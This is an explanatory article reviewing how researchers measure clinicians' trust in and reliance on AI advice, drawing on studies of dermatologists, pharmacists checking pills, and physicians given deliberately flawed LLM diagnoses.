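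Doctors who do what the chatbot recommends may not be doing it because of the chatbot. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, found that the tool often reinforced decisions instead of changing them. Suppose a doctor plans to prescribe 5 milligrams of amlodipine, reads that this dose is appropriate, and prescribes it. The log would show a question and the pharmacy record would show a matching prescription, even though the advice didn't change the doctor's decision.

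A hospital could test whether stated trust predicts how doctors use its own dosing program. It would survey doctors about their trust before the launch, then record for six months how often each one opened the program. Doctors would enter the dose they had in mind before seeing a suggestion, so that researchers could measure how far the final prescription moved towards the advice. This extra step takes time and might discourage use, so the hospital could require it in only a random tenth of cases.

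Doctors may answer less frankly if they know someone will compare their answers with their prescriptions. An outside research team could keep the file that links answers to prescriptions and give managers only group results. Some doctors would still refuse to take part, and they might well be the ones who trust the program least.

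## Whether trust follows the accuracy of the advice

Doctors' trust in a dosing program helps patients only if the program is right. Suppose two doctors each rate their trust in 100 suggested doses on a scale from 1 to 7, and 90 of the doses are right. Dr. Lee gives every dose a 5. Dr. Khan gives the right doses 5.4 on average and the wrong ones 1.4. A survey that reported only average trust would show 5.0 for both doctors, even though only Dr. Khan trusted the wrong doses less than the right ones.

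### How researchers measure calibration

To test whether trust is calibrated, researchers show clinicians a mix of right and wrong recommendations, ask them to rate their trust in each one, and record which ones they accept. The researchers then compare trust ratings and acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. The sepsis experiment by Nagendran and colleagues could not test this because it measured how close doctors' doses came to the AI's, not whether either dose was right.

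If clinicians rate the advice before learning whether it was right, their ratings show whether they can spot a mistake, whereas ratings given afterwards show how they react to being told about one. A pharmacist could follow wrong advice without noticing the mistake, then lower the rating after learning the result.

A doctor who accepts advice may have already made the same decision, so researchers often ask for a decision before showing the advice and again afterward. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, 20 of which used this two-step design. Raees and Papangelis warn that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. However, 20 of the 22 experiments tested novices, who may be worse than clinicians at spotting bad advice.

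### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Two measures make use of the first decision. Schemmer and colleagues introduced them in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

- **Relative AI reliance** = wrong first answers that the person corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice
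- **Relative self-reliance** = right first answers that the person kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose a doctor chooses a blood-pressure drug for each of ten patients, sees an AI's advice, and then makes a final choice. Specialists have judged which choices are right.

| Patients | First choice | AI's advice | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Right | Right | Right |
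| 4, 5 and 6 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 7 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 8 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 9 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

For patients 4 to 7, the doctor was wrong and the AI was right. The doctor adopted the advice for three of the four, so relative AI reliance is 75 percent. For patients 8 and 9, the doctor was right and the AI was wrong. The doctor kept the right drug for one of the two, so relative self-reliance is 50 percent. The other four patients don't count towards either measure, because the doctor and the AI were both right or both wrong.

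The doctor's accuracy rose from five patients in ten to seven, but that increase doesn't show that patient 9 received the wrong drug and would have received the right one without the AI.

### Dermatology questions with cited sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues reported both measures for 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, including some about treatment. After each question, they saw a language model's answer and the texts it cited, judged whether each text supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

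The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 of the 171 answers that they got wrong at first and the model got right, a relative AI reliance of 64.3 percent. They kept 31 of the 48 answers that they got right at first and the model got wrong, a relative self-reliance of 64.6 percent.

The study's counts imply that the model was right in 87.5 percent of the 736 decisions. A physician who copied every answer would therefore have been more accurate than the physicians in the study, who were right 82.6 percent of the time, but would have had a relative self-reliance of zero. If accuracy is the only measure, blind copying scores higher than the doctor's own judgment whenever the model is better than the doctor. Physicians who adopted all the right advice and resisted all the wrong advice would have reached 94 percent accuracy.

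The physicians' judgements of the cited texts had a strong link to what they did next:

| | At least one text judged supportive | No text judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

These were judgements of sources, not trust ratings, but both can lead a physician to depend on an answer. They were a useful guide on average, since the model was right on 93 percent of the questions for which most raters found a supporting text and on 66 percent of the others. The risk lay in the exceptions, when a text seemed to support a wrong answer and most physicians gave up a right one. Doctors who use OpenEvidence face a similar risk because its answers also come with citations.

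The 34.8 percent is based on only 23 decisions, and the texts may not have caused the physicians to change their minds. The physicians judged the texts after seeing the model's answer, so those who already doubted their own answers may have judged the texts more generously. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, and such a group might have corrected some mistakes too.

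Other dermatologists have been far less willing to change their minds. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 of them to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant with AI advice. Relative AI reliance was 10.0 percent and relative self-reliance was 85.6 percent. A doctor who ignored all advice would score 100 percent on self-reliance, so the high figure is not evidence of good judgement. One possible reason for the contrast is that a cited text can supply a fact the doctor had forgotten, while a label on an image offers little to check.

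Küper and colleagues also found that dermatologists who were more inclined to trust technology in general reported more trust in the system and relied on it more. Greater reliance is useful only when the advice is right.

### Trust ratings over 21 cases

In a pilot published in October 2026, Choudhury and colleagues directly compared trust in right and wrong advice. Sixty-eight clinicians, mostly nurses, each judged recommendations for 21 invented patients. The trust score was the average of three ratings from 1 to 7: how much they trusted the recommendation, how transparent they found it, and how likely they were to act on it.

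Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were wrong. The right ones were rated about 0.8 points higher for trust, a modest difference given how widely the ratings varied. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen right recommendation would score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if trust were unrelated to accuracy.

Participants accepted 84 percent of the right advice and 50 percent of the wrong advice, so they made the right decision in 66 percent of cases. Rejecting all the advice would have been right in 52 percent. Half the participants had only 45 seconds per case, and the team counted their 50 unrecorded decisions as rejections. Leaving those out raises the two acceptance rates only to 87 and 52 percent.

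Each participant saw one of two series of cases. Both series began with four correct recommendations. In series A, average trust rose from 5.04 to 5.38 over those four, then dropped to 3.56 for the fifth, which was wrong. Trust dropped before anyone had learned of the mistake, so some participants probably suspected an error, but 16 of the 34 accepted the recommendation. In series B, average trust in the fifth recommendation was almost the same, at 3.54, and 12 of 34 participants accepted it.

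Trust in series A then kept falling and ended at 3.21. A decline was reasonable, because participants received feedback after every case and the AI was wrong more often than right. Trust in series B showed no such trend and ended at 4.32. The reason for this difference is unclear from the pilot, because the two series used different cases and only series B had a time limit.

In both series, participants who trusted one recommendation more also tended to trust the next one more. They may have carried over an impression of the AI, or some people may simply give high ratings. A more worrying exploratory result is that trust distinguished right from wrong advice less well in cases participants found difficult, which is when a clinician has most reason to ask for help. (In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, too, usefulness ratings barely separated wrong advice from right.)

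This pilot cannot measure relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance because participants did not give their own answers before seeing the AI's. A participant who rejected a wrong recommendation may have had an even worse answer in mind.

### Pharmacists checking pills

Two experiments from the University of Michigan collected far more trust ratings per person, but they tested drug checking rather than drug choice. Pharmacists compared a photograph of a filled bottle with a reference image of the prescribed pill, then accepted or rejected the bottle. The screen showed the evidence they needed for the right answer, whereas a doctor choosing between amlodipine and benazepril has no such reference image. The tool in these experiments also differs from the chatbots and general "AI" that most attitude surveys of pharmacists cover.

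In the first experiment in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), 30 US pharmacists checked 100 bottles with an AI's help. The AI approved a wrong drug twice (misses) and rejected a right one 16 times (false alarms). After each decision, the pharmacists learned whether the bottle was correctly filled and then marked their trust on a line from "not at all" to "completely". Their ratings therefore show how trust changes once pharmacists know about a mistake, but not whether they can spot one before being told.

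The AI's mistakes lowered pharmacists' trust more than its correct advice raised it. Missed errors lowered trust more than false alarms did, which makes sense because a missed error could send a patient home with the wrong drug, while a false alarm leads to a second look. But the difference between misses and false alarms was clear only among the half of the pharmacists who saw a histogram of the AI's certainty. One explanation is that the AI looked confident when it missed an error.

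At the end, the pharmacists who saw the histogram trusted the AI more (p = 0.04). The team used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. When the AI rightly rejected a bottle, however, trust fell among pharmacists who had the histogram and rose among those who didn't, probably because the histogram usually showed uncertainty in these cases.

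*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of the same 30 pharmacists. The table gives the percentage that were correct.

| Bottle and advice | No AI | AI without histogram | AI with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, AI approves | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI rejects | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
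| Right drug, AI rejects (false alarm) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves (miss) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

(The pharmacists without AI checked a different set of bottles, so their figures distinguish only right drugs from wrong ones.)

False alarms clearly misled some pharmacists. The evidence on misses is much weaker, although Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected against them. Each pharmacist saw two misses. The 15 pharmacists with the histogram got 25 of their 30 decisions right, and the 15 without it got 23 of 30.

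Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) used eye-tracking in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* and found that the same pharmacists looked longer at the pill images when the advice was wrong. The pharmacists may have been trying to resolve a conflict between the advice and what they could see.

The second experiment, reported by Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, varied the timing of the advice. Fifty pharmacists checked 100 bottles with the advice visible from the start and another 100 with an alert that appeared only if the AI contradicted their decision. They rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every bottle.

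Trust fell the most, by about 18 points, when a false alarm challenged a pharmacist's correct decision. It fell by 16 points when the wrong advice had been visible from the start, and by only 11 when the pharmacist had made the same mistake as the AI and no alert appeared. Pharmacists may be more forgiving of an AI's mistake when they have made it too.

In this experiment, false alarms seemed to reduce trust more than misses did, the reverse of the 2025 result. But the paper's counts of the two kinds of error do not match the design it describes, so the reversal may be a labelling mistake.

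The pharmacists rated their trust and made a decision for every bottle, so the team could test whether high trust after one bottle made them more likely to follow wrong advice on the next. Neither trust paper reports that analysis.

### Physicians given wrong diagnoses at random

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) used random assignment to test the effect of wrong advice. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted mistakes in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's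 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Even after 20 hours of training, physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those given error-free advice. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If all of it came from the three flawed cases, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower.

Because physicians were randomly assigned to receive flawed advice, this is stronger evidence of cause than the dermatology study's link between cited texts and changed answers. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice, not with no advice. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a Saudi university's announcement of a talk on the research, wrongly calls the comparison group "unassisted". Some of the 14 points may reflect help that physicians did not receive, rather than correct diagnoses they abandoned.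 Automation bias in the strict sense requires that the physician's own judgement would have been right. Showing that would require a first answer from each physician or a third group without AI.

### Small samples and too many mistakes

All these experiments used invented or selected cases, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. The cases can also be out of date. For their pilot, Choudhury and colleagues took the correct diagnoses from a 2010 textbook, and one physician then approved them.

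Most of the researchers also made the AI wrong unusually often, because otherwise there would have been too few mistakes to study.

| Experiment | Task | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology questions | 12.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Checking pills | 18% |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | Checking pills | About 21% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Diagnosis | 50% in one group, none in the other |
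| Choudhury and colleagues | Accepting a diagnosis and recommendation | 52% |

Lowering the pill-recognition model's accuracy from its normal level of about 98.5 percent to 79 percent makes its alerts much less reliable. Suppose a pharmacist working alone is right 91 percent of the time, as in the 2025 trial, and makes mistakes on different bottles from the AI. When the two disagree, the AI would be right about 86 percent of the time at its normal accuracy, but only about 30 percent of the time at the lowered accuracy. Pharmacists who learned to resent alerts in the experiment might therefore welcome them at work.

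Rare mistakes could make clinicians either more or less careful. Kim and colleagues suggest that an error stands out more when the AI is nearly always right. But a long run of good advice can make people stop checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a mammography experiment in which 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, then 40 more, 12 of which were wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3 percent when it was right.

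A study with a realistic error rate would need many more physicians. The dermatology study did not plant any mistakes, and only 48 of its 736 decisions could test whether physicians resist wrong advice. If the model had been wrong 2 percent of the time instead of 12.5 percent, the team would have needed about 290 physicians instead of 46 to collect the same number of these decisions. A hospital could collect them more cheaply from its own prescribing software if specialists later judged which recommendations were wrong.

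### Questions that only a survey can answer

Calibration experiments test how clinicians handle the advice they receive. They cannot show how many clinicians want the tool, which patients they would exclude, or whether they would accept legal responsibility for what it prescribes. For example, a pharmacist might catch every wrong pill in the Michigan experiments and still refuse to fill an amlodipine renewal that no clinician had approved.

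Experiments also leave out doctors' reasons for accepting or rejecting advice. Two doctors who reject the same correct dose look identical in the data, even if one doubted the calculation and the other feared a lawsuit. Better evidence of the program's accuracy might persuade the first doctor but would do little for the second, and a hospital would have to ask them to learn which reason applied.
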